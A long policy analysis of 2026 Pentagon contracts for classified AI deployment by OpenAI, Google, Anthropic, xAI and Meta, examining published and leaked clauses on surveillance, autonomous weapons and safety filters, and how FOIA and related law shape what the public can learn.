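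Most of the evidence on xAI comes from its customer, the government. The Pentagon's May announcement does not name xAI, because the company had become part of SpaceX. xAI didn't answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. The records The Intercept obtained contain no section on oversight for xAI or Google, but this means little, because the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks. None of this evidence concerns how xAI's general usage rules treat governments.

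### The Pentagon's announcement of 1 May 2026

The Pentagon could have filled some of these gaps. On 1 May it announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that OpenAI and the seven companies Warren later wrote to would deploy AI on its classified networks. Some reports counted seven companies instead of eight because Oracle joined later that day, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The agreements cover one network environment for information classified up to secret and another for more tightly restricted data.

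The Pentagon described the purposes very broadly. The companies' tools would "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". The only words about limits were that the deployment was for "lawful operational use". The announcement left out:

- which models each company would supply, and at what price
- whether all eight had accepted the same terms
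- any prohibited use, including the red lines OpenAI had been advertising for two months
- who could change the safety filters
- what the companies would be able to see of the military's use

In July Warren asked the companies about most of these points. She also asked whether the agreements prohibited support for immigration enforcement inside the United States, and what uses each company believed the Pentagon intended.

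The Pentagon's press release didn't mention OpenAI's red lines. They may still have applied, since a press release doesn't have to list a contract's terms, but the Pentagon could have confirmed them in one sentence. It did report that in five months 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, to generate tens of millions of prompts. It can evidently publish some facts about its use of AI without revealing missions.

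The table compares each company's general policy with what it announced about government work, and with what came out some other way.

| Company | General policy | What it announced about government work | What came out through leaks, lawsuits or the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans weapons work and unapproved national security use, with case-by-case exceptions | Red lines and excerpts from its February 2026 agreement | Records in The Intercept show that its engineers can work alongside military commands |
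| Anthropic | Bans targeting software and tracking without consent, but government contracts may differ | Exceptions for selected agencies in 2024 and two red lines in 2026 | Press reports of Claude's use in Iran and in the Maduro raid |
| Google | Bans tracking without consent, with no rule on weapons as such or on government customers | Support for classified work, with mostly non-combat examples | Leaked terms in Tom's Hardware require it to help adjust safety filters on request |
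| Meta | Llama policy bans military use | An exception in 2024, with named partners and uses | The Intercept's records cover only the other four companies |
| xAI | Not compared | A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 | The Pentagon named its parent, SpaceX, in the May announcement |

The last column contains the facts that people argued about most in 2026, partly because reporters look for what companies leave out. Leaks may therefore exaggerate how much of the military work is controversial. The companies also had legitimate reasons not to disclose some of that work. For example, Anthropic could not reasonably have announced Claude's part in a raid beforehand.

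The 2025 contracts also make some of the red lines harder to interpret. According to The Intercept, all four companies agreed to help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic later advertised. The phrase can also cover supply drones and software agents, so it isn't proof that either company agreed to build autonomous weapons.

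### What the companies know about military use

Even when a policy accurately describes what a customer may do, the company may not know what the customer actually does. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed 120 schoolchildren. Asked about the strike in June, Amodei said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used", as Manson and Chang report in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (2026). The Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

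Central Command, which was using Claude through Palantir's Maven system, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day.

Amodei nevertheless maintained that this use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he couldn't know whether anyone had followed that principle without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have meant only that the Pentagon had accepted the principle as a rule, which he could know, but that wouldn't show that anyone followed it in Minab.

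Amodei's standard also differed from the one Anthropic had published. The company's exceptions page kept the weapons ban for every government customer and included no rule about who makes the final decision. He was presumably applying Pentagon-specific terms that the public couldn't read.

Better records might not settle whether human control was real, because a log could show that an officer approved a target but not how carefully she considered it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned Manson and Chang that targeting could become so fast that human approval would be little more than a "rubber stamp". Shanahan worried that officers would use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones.

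Amodei's answer also raises doubts about whether companies describe enforcement accurately. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team monitors use and can suspend customers who break the rules. That is plausible when a business sends its requests to Anthropic's servers. But in Iran, Claude was running inside another company's product for a military customer, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, couldn't say what Claude had done.

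Meta is even less able to detect violations of its usage policy for Llama, because a contractor can download the model and run it on its own machines. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, but people who know of one on a classified network may not be allowed to tell Meta.

OpenAI is more candid about this problem. It accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, and argues that government officials should provide the oversight. It also thinks companies should not deploy powerful systems where no suitable overseer can monitor their use. A military has good reasons not to let a vendor watch its operations, so a company isn't necessarily at fault for not knowing how its systems are used. But it shouldn't then imply that it is enforcing its policy. Only the government can supply the missing facts about what its officials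 did.

### Whether a usage policy has to stay general

Companies reply that they can't write a usage policy around a few government customers. After OpenAI deleted its military ban, its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles" easy to remember and apply, because people everywhere were using its tools and building their own chatbots with them. He argued that a rule such as "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp. He also mentioned national security projects that OpenAI wanted to pursue, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

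General wording has some advantages, since a company can't foresee every military use and a long list of permitted tasks would soon be out of date. It also lets the company act against a harmful use that nobody thought to prohibit. But when The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say. OpenAI could have answered that question without making its policy longer.

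Companies can also be specific when they want to. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including housing, credit and school admissions, in which a qualified person must review Claude's recommendations about individuals. OpenAI specifies which outputs customers may not use to train rival models, including labels, rankings and grading rubrics.

A company can also keep its main policy general and describe government exceptions elsewhere. Anthropic did this in a few paragraphs on its help page, which listed a permitted use, bans that stayed in force and the criteria for choosing agencies. The page was specific enough for outsiders to compare it with reports from Iran and ask whether it was still accurate. A company that wants to avoid such questions has a reason to prefer general wording, whether or not customers find it easier to remember.

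## What the known contract clauses of OpenAI and Google show

Readers can't learn from a usage policy what the Pentagon may do with a model, so the best public evidence is the wording of the contracts. OpenAI published several clauses on 28 February 2026 and two more sentences on 2 March. Outsiders know Google's terms only from a leak in April.

These terms now govern more of the military's work than they did when OpenAI signed. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified systems away from Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users of Palantir's Maven system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster.

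### OpenAI's clauses of 28 February

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". This allows any lawful use that the protocols don't forbid. OpenAI did not publish the protocols or say who writes them. They could limit the military a good deal if they are the company's own, but officials can presumably rewrite them if they are the Pentagon's.

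OpenAI's red line on weapons bars anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but the contract clause is narrower. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct such weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore bans only what another rule already bans. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require manual control of each weapon. A weapon that met the directive's conditions would probably fall outside the ban.

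The weapons clause also cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive, which requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. If the Pentagon later relaxed the directive, OpenAI might be able to insist on the older testing standard. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The ban itself refers to "Department policy" with no date, so a new policy that required less human control could narrow the ban.

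OpenAI also makes a technical argument. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. According to the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic thought this made no difference because the model would always be in the cloud. A model on a distant server could still choose a target and send it to a drone while the connection held.

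The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure as the one on weapons. It bars the system from taking over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing rules. It adds no approval requirement of its own, so it is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which rules out high-stakes automated decisions in general.

In the clause on intelligence work, the Pentagon promises to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), other named laws and its own directives, which it has to do anyway. The clause then rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", which is hard to parse. A surveillance programme with some legal limits would arguably not be unconstrained. OpenAI said its contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance was not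 a lawful use, but none of the clauses it published that day states this directly.

The last clause bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". Those exceptions can be large. For example, the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy troops inside the country in some emergencies, and the clause would then allow whatever the statute allowed.

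Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology that the published text gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit a lawful use. She still sees some value in repeating the law in a contract. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement. The people under surveillance probably couldn't sue for that breach, because they aren't parties to the contract.

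The Pentagon is the first to interpret all of these clauses. Altman told OpenAI's staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites. Altman also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal. thezvi could not reconcile the two statements. OpenAI would seemingly have to interpret the law itself to refuse such an order.

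OpenAI describes termination as its remedy for a breach. Termination would withdraw the model from every task, including the lawful ones, and Tillipman points out that it would come after the disputed use. A company might hesitate to end a large contract over one breach, especially if the military were using the model in a war.

### The additions of 2 March

Critics quickly noticed the words "private information". Axios reported that this wording would have allowed the Pentagon to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Altman approached Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI announced new wording three days after the deal.

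Under one added sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and ...". According to another, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the prohibition covered purchased phone location records and data from fitness apps, according to Fortune (2026).

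The sentence on purchased data is the only published wording that clearly seems to forbid something the law allows. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the law currently lets the government buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who criticised OpenAI's selective quotation, said the sentence is a new and needed restriction if the parties carry it out in good faith.

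The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken that restriction. Intelligence agencies have long distinguished between targeting Americans and collecting their data "incidentally" while targeting someone else. EFF notes that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental. According to Tech Policy Press, one question the amendment left open is how it affects incidental collection.

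The Intercept gives an example of how much an adverb can obscure. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and when Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

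The same thing could happen with a model. Suppose an analyst has a model search purchased data for a foreign agent in Chicago, and it returns the names of fifty Americans who spent time near him. The Pentagon could call those names incidental, even though they were foreseeable. Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable incidental results or require officials to follow set procedures whenever a model produces them.

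Lawyers also disagree about two phrases that introduce the new limits. "Consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban, or it could mean that the ban goes no further than the law. Given the structure of the rest of the agreement, Tillipman thinks the phrase leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The other phrase is "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". Carson thought a hostile lawyer could call this weaker than a plain "this limitation prohibits". But it also puts one of the Pentagon's interpretations in writing, so officials would find it awkward to argue later that purchased data was never covered.

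OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, but it published no clause to that effect. Mulligan's list also included the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. OpenAI wrote in its post that serving these agencies would require a new agreement, whereas Altman wrote on X that it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification is probably easier to get, and the public might not hear about it.

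Carson doubted that the contract contained this exclusion, since it would keep the tools from intelligence analysts during the war with Iran. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

Even if the exclusion is real, it covers less than a casual reader might assume. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate contract with the command when it gave the assurance. The procurement record on HigherGov describes a one-year agreement from October 2025, worth up to $3.5 million, for "AI platform training". The contract doesn't make the assurance false, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But it is close to the NSA, and when Poulson reported this, OpenAI's board included Paul Nakasone, who used to run both.

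### The exceptions Anthropic requested

Anthropic wanted its two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, to apply even where the government considered those uses lawful. OpenAI tied its clauses to existing law instead.

Anthropic was not trying to avoid military work in general. The day before the talks collapsed, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis and simulation. Anthropic said its Pentagon contracts had never included either of the two disputed uses.

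Anthropic's proposed wording isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with OpenAI's line by line. "Mass domestic surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law, and without a definition Anthropic might also have faced disputes over what the exception covered. An explicit exception would still have been a better basis for objecting to a lawful use than a clause that refers back to the law.

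thezvi gives the fullest account of the failed talks, partly from private sources who may be wrong or biased. One quarrel was over the words "as appropriate". The Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers thought this let officials decide that no override was appropriate. There could be an honest reason for that, since an enemy might exploit an override. But it would leave the promise with little force.

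According to thezvi, by the end of the negotiations the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of that phrase. Anthropic was willing to allow some work under FISA, provided it didn't have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The Pentagon insisted on that analysis, and the two sides didn't reach a deal.

If this is right, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording on purchased data within days of refusing a similar limit from Anthropic. It may have thought that OpenAI's wording still allowed the analysis it wanted. Distrust could also explain the difference, since a Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic had "personal vendettas". The published clauses don't show which explanation is correct, but if the first one is, OpenAI's new protection would have almost no effect.

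thezvi also disputes OpenAI's claim to have better technical safeguards than its competitors. By this account, Anthropic's classified version of Claude already had trained refusals, separate classifiers and company engineers on hand. Nobody has shown whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed those safeguards or the Pentagon merely put up with them. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's.

### Google's leaked terms

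The Information first reported Google's classified deal, citing one anonymous source, and Reuters could not verify the report. A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson later confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and the spokesperson called it an amendment to an existing contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The exact wording of the agreement remains unconfirmed.

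According to the leaked wording in The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance". The sentence also covers autonomous weapons, "including target selection", and ends "without appropriate human oversight and control".

"Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, because lawyers normally use "shall" for a duty and "should" for an expectation. The phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance under suitable supervision without contradicting the sentence. The leaked text does mention target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses don't, but that helps little if the sentence only states an expectation.

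Two other leaked terms make the limits harder to enforce. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The agreement also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The published reports mention no remedy if the Pentagon does something the parties agreed it should not do.

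Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* compared Google's duty to adjust its filters with OpenAI's claim of "full discretion" over its own, and called Google's contract more permissive. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told Axios that it remained committed to a "consensus" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but that statement doesn't describe what its contract requires.

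The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the wording that Reuters relayed mentions both. Both accounts can be right if that wording isn't binding. A leak can do little to settle such differences when readers can't see the rest of the document.

### One request under each wording

Suppose an office at a military command in the United States buys a year of location records for every phone in one city from a data broker. An analyst there asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships, and to write a profile of each person.

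This is plausible, because the Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought Americans' location data and used it without a warrant, as the New York Times reported in 2021. The Pentagon told Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. The agency didn't have today's language models, which could write a profile of every resident in the time an analyst once needed for a few.

| Wording | May the analyst do it? | What would settle the answer |
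|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" with no other limits | Probably yes | The government's legal opinion on analysing purchased data with AI |
| OpenAI's clauses of 28 February | Probably yes | Whether "private information" includes data that anyone can buy |
| OpenAI's additions of 2 March | No in ordinary English, possibly yes to a determined lawyer | Definitions of "surveillance", "tracking", "monitoring" and "identifiable" |
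| Anthropic's requested exception | Probably no | How Anthropic's draft defined mass domestic surveillance |
| Google's leaked terms | The parties agreed that she "should not", but Google apparently couldn't veto it if it is lawful | Whether "should not" creates a duty, and who judges the human oversight |

The February clause on private information applies only to "intelligence activities". If the analyst works on base security, the Pentagon could argue that the clause doesn't apply to her. If she does work in intelligence, the directives the clause cites require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and profiling a whole city would be hard to fit within one.

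Most people would say that the March additions forbid her request, but Carson, in a post that thezvi reproduces, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around them. FISA uses "surveillance" for intercepting communications, so the lawyer would say that studying purchased records is only data analysis. The lawyer would also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single question about who was on a certain street on 2 March would be neither.

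The analyst's request is harder to defend in this way, because a profile based on a year of someone's movements looks like tracking under almost any definition. She might have to break it into one-off questions. Carson thought the Pentagon would "maybe" interpret the clause as his imaginary lawyer did, and added that intelligence work ultimately depends on people acting in good faith.

The clause also leaves out some of the city's residents, because "U.S. persons" is a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents but generally not foreign students or people without legal status. The analyst could profile people outside that definition without breaching the March additions. Location records also tend to identify a phone by a number instead of a name, so the Pentagon might argue that they aren't "identifiable" until somebody matches the number to a person, which is what the analyst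 has asked the model to do.

OpenAI's safety stack might block her request even if the contract allows it. But a filter may receive only coordinates and device numbers, which don't show that the phones belong to Americans. OpenAI says it would decide whether to keep any block in place. Under the leaked terms, Google would have to help change its filter if the government asked.

### What OpenAI has not published

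OpenAI never said what type of contract it had signed. HigherGov describes OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an other transaction agreement that runs until June 2027, and the records released to The Intercept list the classified deployment among later amendments to the 2025 deals. The February clauses are therefore probably part of an other transaction agreement, so any dispute procedure would have to be in the unpublished text.

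The published clauses contain no definitions. The worked example depends on what four or five undefined words mean, and "independently direct" could raise the same problem in a dispute over a weapon. If a person approves a list of targets in the morning, the system's later choices might no longer count as independent.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes in the law would not loosen the limits. If Congress weakened FISA in 2027, for example, the Pentagon would still have to follow the 2026 version when it used OpenAI's models. This would be a restriction beyond existing law, as Tillipman acknowledges in Washington Technology. But the published clauses include a date only for Directive 3000.09. Tillipman would look for a phrase such as "as in effect on" a certain date, and OpenAI hasn't published one. According to thezvi,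 almost every legal opinion on the question disagreed with OpenAI's interpretation.

OpenAI also has not published the text that determines whether its safety stack or the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails. thezvi reports that people on both sides of the Anthropic talks believed it would be illegal for a company to design its safeguards to refuse lawful requests once its contract allowed all lawful use. If that is right, OpenAI's "full discretion" would mostly cover requests that were unlawful or unsafe for some other reason. OpenAI says it will not remove key safeguards for national security work. Altman told staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was relying on the Pentagon's patience at least as much as on the contract.

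The termination terms are also secret. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government broke it, but the public doesn't know how much notice OpenAI would have to give, whether the Pentagon could first correct the breach, or whether OpenAI would have to keep supplying the model in the meantime. If OpenAI had to give six months' notice, its right to leave would do little for someone the military was already watching.

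Maven's users now have ChatGPT models, which may be running under a commercial agreement between Palantir and OpenAI. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows whether its February clauses apply to them.

### The redacted records and "minimal refusal rates"

Some of this text may already be in the records the government released to The Intercept under FOIA. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment, for example, could show who monitors the system and what happens when they find a problem. OpenAI has advertised its cleared engineers and safety researchers as a reason to trust the deal, so it had a strong reason to ask the Pentagon to release at least the sentences that describe their role.

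The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" began with the same records. A version of the contract numbered P00003 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", and lists their testing and refinement among OpenAI's deliverables. The Intercept reported that a separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number.

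OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft and never agreed to it. The records could be consistent with that, because a draft and a final version might both be numbered P00003, and the signed page doesn't show which text was attached.

The Pentagon's account changed over several days. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested "stray voltage or wires crossing" and said the document might be a draft. He promised a full explanation but then stopped replying. Another spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase.

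The Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then took that back and promised to share the correct version, but gave no date. That version does not seem to have been made public by early December 2026, so the dispute remains unresolved.

The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing one definition from the final P00003. The February amendment doesn't help, because the government redacted everything below the same heading about Mission Models.

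The disputed phrase is open to interpretation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought it probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model that doesn't refuse ordinary military questions. The public version of ChatGPT, for instance, refused The Intercept's request to rank targets for drone strikes, and no military could use a targeting assistant that did the same. OpenAI could train a model to refuse very little and still block some uses with separate filters, so the clause could be consistent with its promise to keep a safety stack. But knowing about the clause would have helped people judge how much to rely on that promise.

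### Whether the excerpts informed people or reassured them

After OpenAI published clauses, critics found a gap in the phrase "private information", which led to new text within days. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash rather than to any formal legal or governance review.

OpenAI's clauses also gave people a standard for judging Google's deal two months later. Axios could call Google's terms more permissive because OpenAI had said something about its own. But the comparison didn't improve Google's terms. More than 560 Google employees published a letter against classified military work on Monday, 27 April, and Bloomberg Government reported that the company signed at 4 p.m. that day.

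There is also a good case that OpenAI's post gave readers more confidence than the contract text deserved. In the post, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, and said it was "confident that this cannot happen". The clauses published by that day didn't mention purchased data. After the amendment, OpenAI wrote that its tools "will not be used" for domestic surveillance, but included the word "intentionally" only in the clause below that statement.

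Carson thought OpenAI was using legal terms that "ordinary people think mean something different entirely". thezvi believed Altman was sincerely trying to calm the dispute, but criticised OpenAI for claiming protections that the contract didn't provide. thezvi thought the deal depended mainly on mutual trust and the safety stack, and that OpenAI should have said so.

It is unclear how many people the post reassured. Many users deleted ChatGPT that week, and specialists who read the clauses became more critical. The people most likely to be misled were those who read only OpenAI's summary, perhaps because a page that quotes the contract looks like proof.

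The excerpts informed people because they contained exact wording that a lawyer could examine. OpenAI could publish more of this wording without describing any operation. A definition of "surveillance" or a sentence on who can override a filter would reveal little about what the military is doing in Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, called it "bizarre" to promote a contract to the public without letting the public read it.

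## What existing law already brings into the open, and what it lets stay secret

The public has seen some of OpenAI's clauses because OpenAI chose to publish them, and Google's because somebody leaked them. Several laws make facts public without depending on a company's choice or a leak. Anyone can request a copy of a federal contract, agencies post data on their spending and on some of their uses of AI, and a company that sells shares to the public must warn investors about its risks. A new duty to disclose is needed only if these laws leave out something the public is owed. They are fairly good at showing who sold something to the government and for how much, but much worse at showing what the government may do with it.

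### How a FOIA request works

A requester under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) writes to the agency that holds the record and describes it clearly enough for staff to find it, but doesn't have to give a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, though requests for military records often take far longer.

Staff then search for the record and black out whatever they think one of the Act's nine exemptions covers. They must release any remaining text they can reasonably separate. If the record contains a company's business information, the agency normally asks the company whether it objects, so the company can argue for redactions before the requester sees anything.

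The requester can appeal a refusal within the agency and then sue in federal court. She can also sue if the agency misses the deadline. The judge decides afresh whether the agency may withhold the material, and the agency has to justify what it withheld, usually with sworn statements and an index of the redactions. Judges can read the full document in private, but they tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security. Suing therefore helps most against delay and redactions that have little to do with national security.

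Since 2016, to withhold a record, an agency has also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. It cannot withhold a contract merely because an official finds it embarrassing.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if they expect its disclosure to cause identifiable damage to national security, and they may not classify it to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A description of how a model helps plan air strikes would easily qualify, but a promise to obey the Fourth Amendment would be hard to classify on its own, even if the model runs on a classified network.

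### The five-year shield for proposals

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The most relevant one here is section 4021(i) of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which Congress added in 1997 for other transaction agreements. For five years after the Pentagon receives them, nobody can use FOIA to compel the release of:

- a proposal, its abstract and the supporting documents
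- a business plan that the company submitted in confidence
- technical information that the company submitted in confidence

The protection applies only if the company submitted the material in a process that could lead to an award, competitive or not. A proposal that reached the Pentagon in June 2025 would be protected until June 2030. Section 4021 concerns research, but the Pentagon's authority to buy prototypes, in section 4022, is based on it, so the protection very probably also covers the proposals behind the July 2025 agreements.

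The list doesn't include the signed agreement. That makes sense, because a losing bidder shouldn't have to show competitors its plans, whereas a signed agreement also commits the government. But if the parties copy part of a proposal into the agreement's statement of work, the Pentagon can argue that the copied text is still protected. A clause on permitted uses that Pentagon officials drafted should not be protected, because the company never submitted it.

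Congress used to get more information about these agreements. A 1996 version of the statute required the Pentagon to report every year to the armed services committees on all research transactions of this kind. The Pentagon had to describe each one, assess its military usefulness and explain why an ordinary contract or grant wasn't suitable. Congress repealed this requirement in 2014, shortly before spending through other transactions began to rise steeply. In 2021 it ordered the Pentagon to set up procedures for identifying the organisations that perform individual projects, which suggests that the Pentagon itself had trouble keeping track of who was doing the work.

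Section 130 of the same title of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon withhold "technical data with military or space application" that a company may not lawfully export without approval. An old U.S. Air Force list includes it among the statutes agencies have used under Exemption 3. Section 130 could cover an annex on connecting a model to a weapon, but not a ban on domestic surveillance, which contains no technical data.

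### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. Until 2019, when a company had been required to submit information, courts usually asked whether releasing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

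The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's yearly food-stamp payments. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the payments. A trial judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade group did, and the Supreme Court ruled for it 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

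Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, interpreted "confidential" as it was understood when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, to mean simply private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

This made secrecy easier for AI companies to defend. To call a clause confidential, a vendor now mainly has to show that it keeps such clauses private, which most vendors do. It no longer has to show that a rival could exploit the clause. The reasoning is a little circular, since a company can strengthen its claim to confidentiality by disclosing less.

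The 2016 harm requirement partly restores the need to show harm, which the Court had removed. It didn't apply to the newspaper's request, which was older. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an agency relying on Exemption 4 must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. This isn't fully settled, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release some business information without legal authority, and agencies can argue that this removes the need to show harm.

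Exemption 4 still fits use clauses badly, because it covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. Hegseth ordered his own officials to put "any lawful use" into contracts, so the government didn't obtain those words from OpenAI or Google. A red line that a vendor proposed is a closer case, but a vendor that has advertised its red lines can hardly claim to keep them private.

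Prices are also hard to keep secret. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies that what the government pays for goods or services reflects its own actions, which often weakens a company's claim to confidentiality. Under the same guidance, information is no longer confidential if the agency told the company beforehand that it would publish it. The Pentagon could therefore prevent most Exemption 4 disputes over use clauses, without a new statute, by adding a sentence to its invitations to bid saying that it will publish those clauses.

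A company can also consent to disclosure, because the exemption exists for its benefit. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent it from publishing its whole contract. That may be true of passages the Pentagon has classified, but OpenAI could ask officials to release any text they redacted only to protect the company's business information.

### What The Intercept asked for and received

The Intercept and LASST sensibly excluded drafts from their request, since another exemption protects much of an agency's internal deliberation. They received more than 400 pages, covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments.

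Official announcements had revealed very little about what the companies would do. Dawn reported at the time that they would develop "agentic AI workflows". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military needed 21st-century technology to defeat 21st-century threats.

The agreements are more specific. Each company committed to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included "warfighting", automated decisions, logistics and military intelligence. All four companies agreed that the work would refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

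All four agreements also have a clause on sharing information. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on its AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is going. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. These meetings could be classified or unclassified.

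The parties also agreed to hold joint tabletop exercises, in which engineers and policy staff from all four companies would play through a simulated crisis. Google would run seminars on responsible AI. The companies' forecasts of future risks were meant to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise", so they served military planning as well as safety.

Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration. The most useful discovery may be that the companies selling AI to the Pentagon also advise it. A company that helps write the Pentagon's strategy for frontier AI will profit if that strategy calls for more frontier AI. The Pentagon has a reasonable answer, since it lacks expertise it needs and few people outside these companies have it. But the announcements didn't give voters and competitors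 enough information to weigh that conflict of interest.

Officials redacted the items added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, but released a passage from the same amendment that lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands and in theatres of war. An enemy seems unlikely to learn more from the oversight rules than from that passage.

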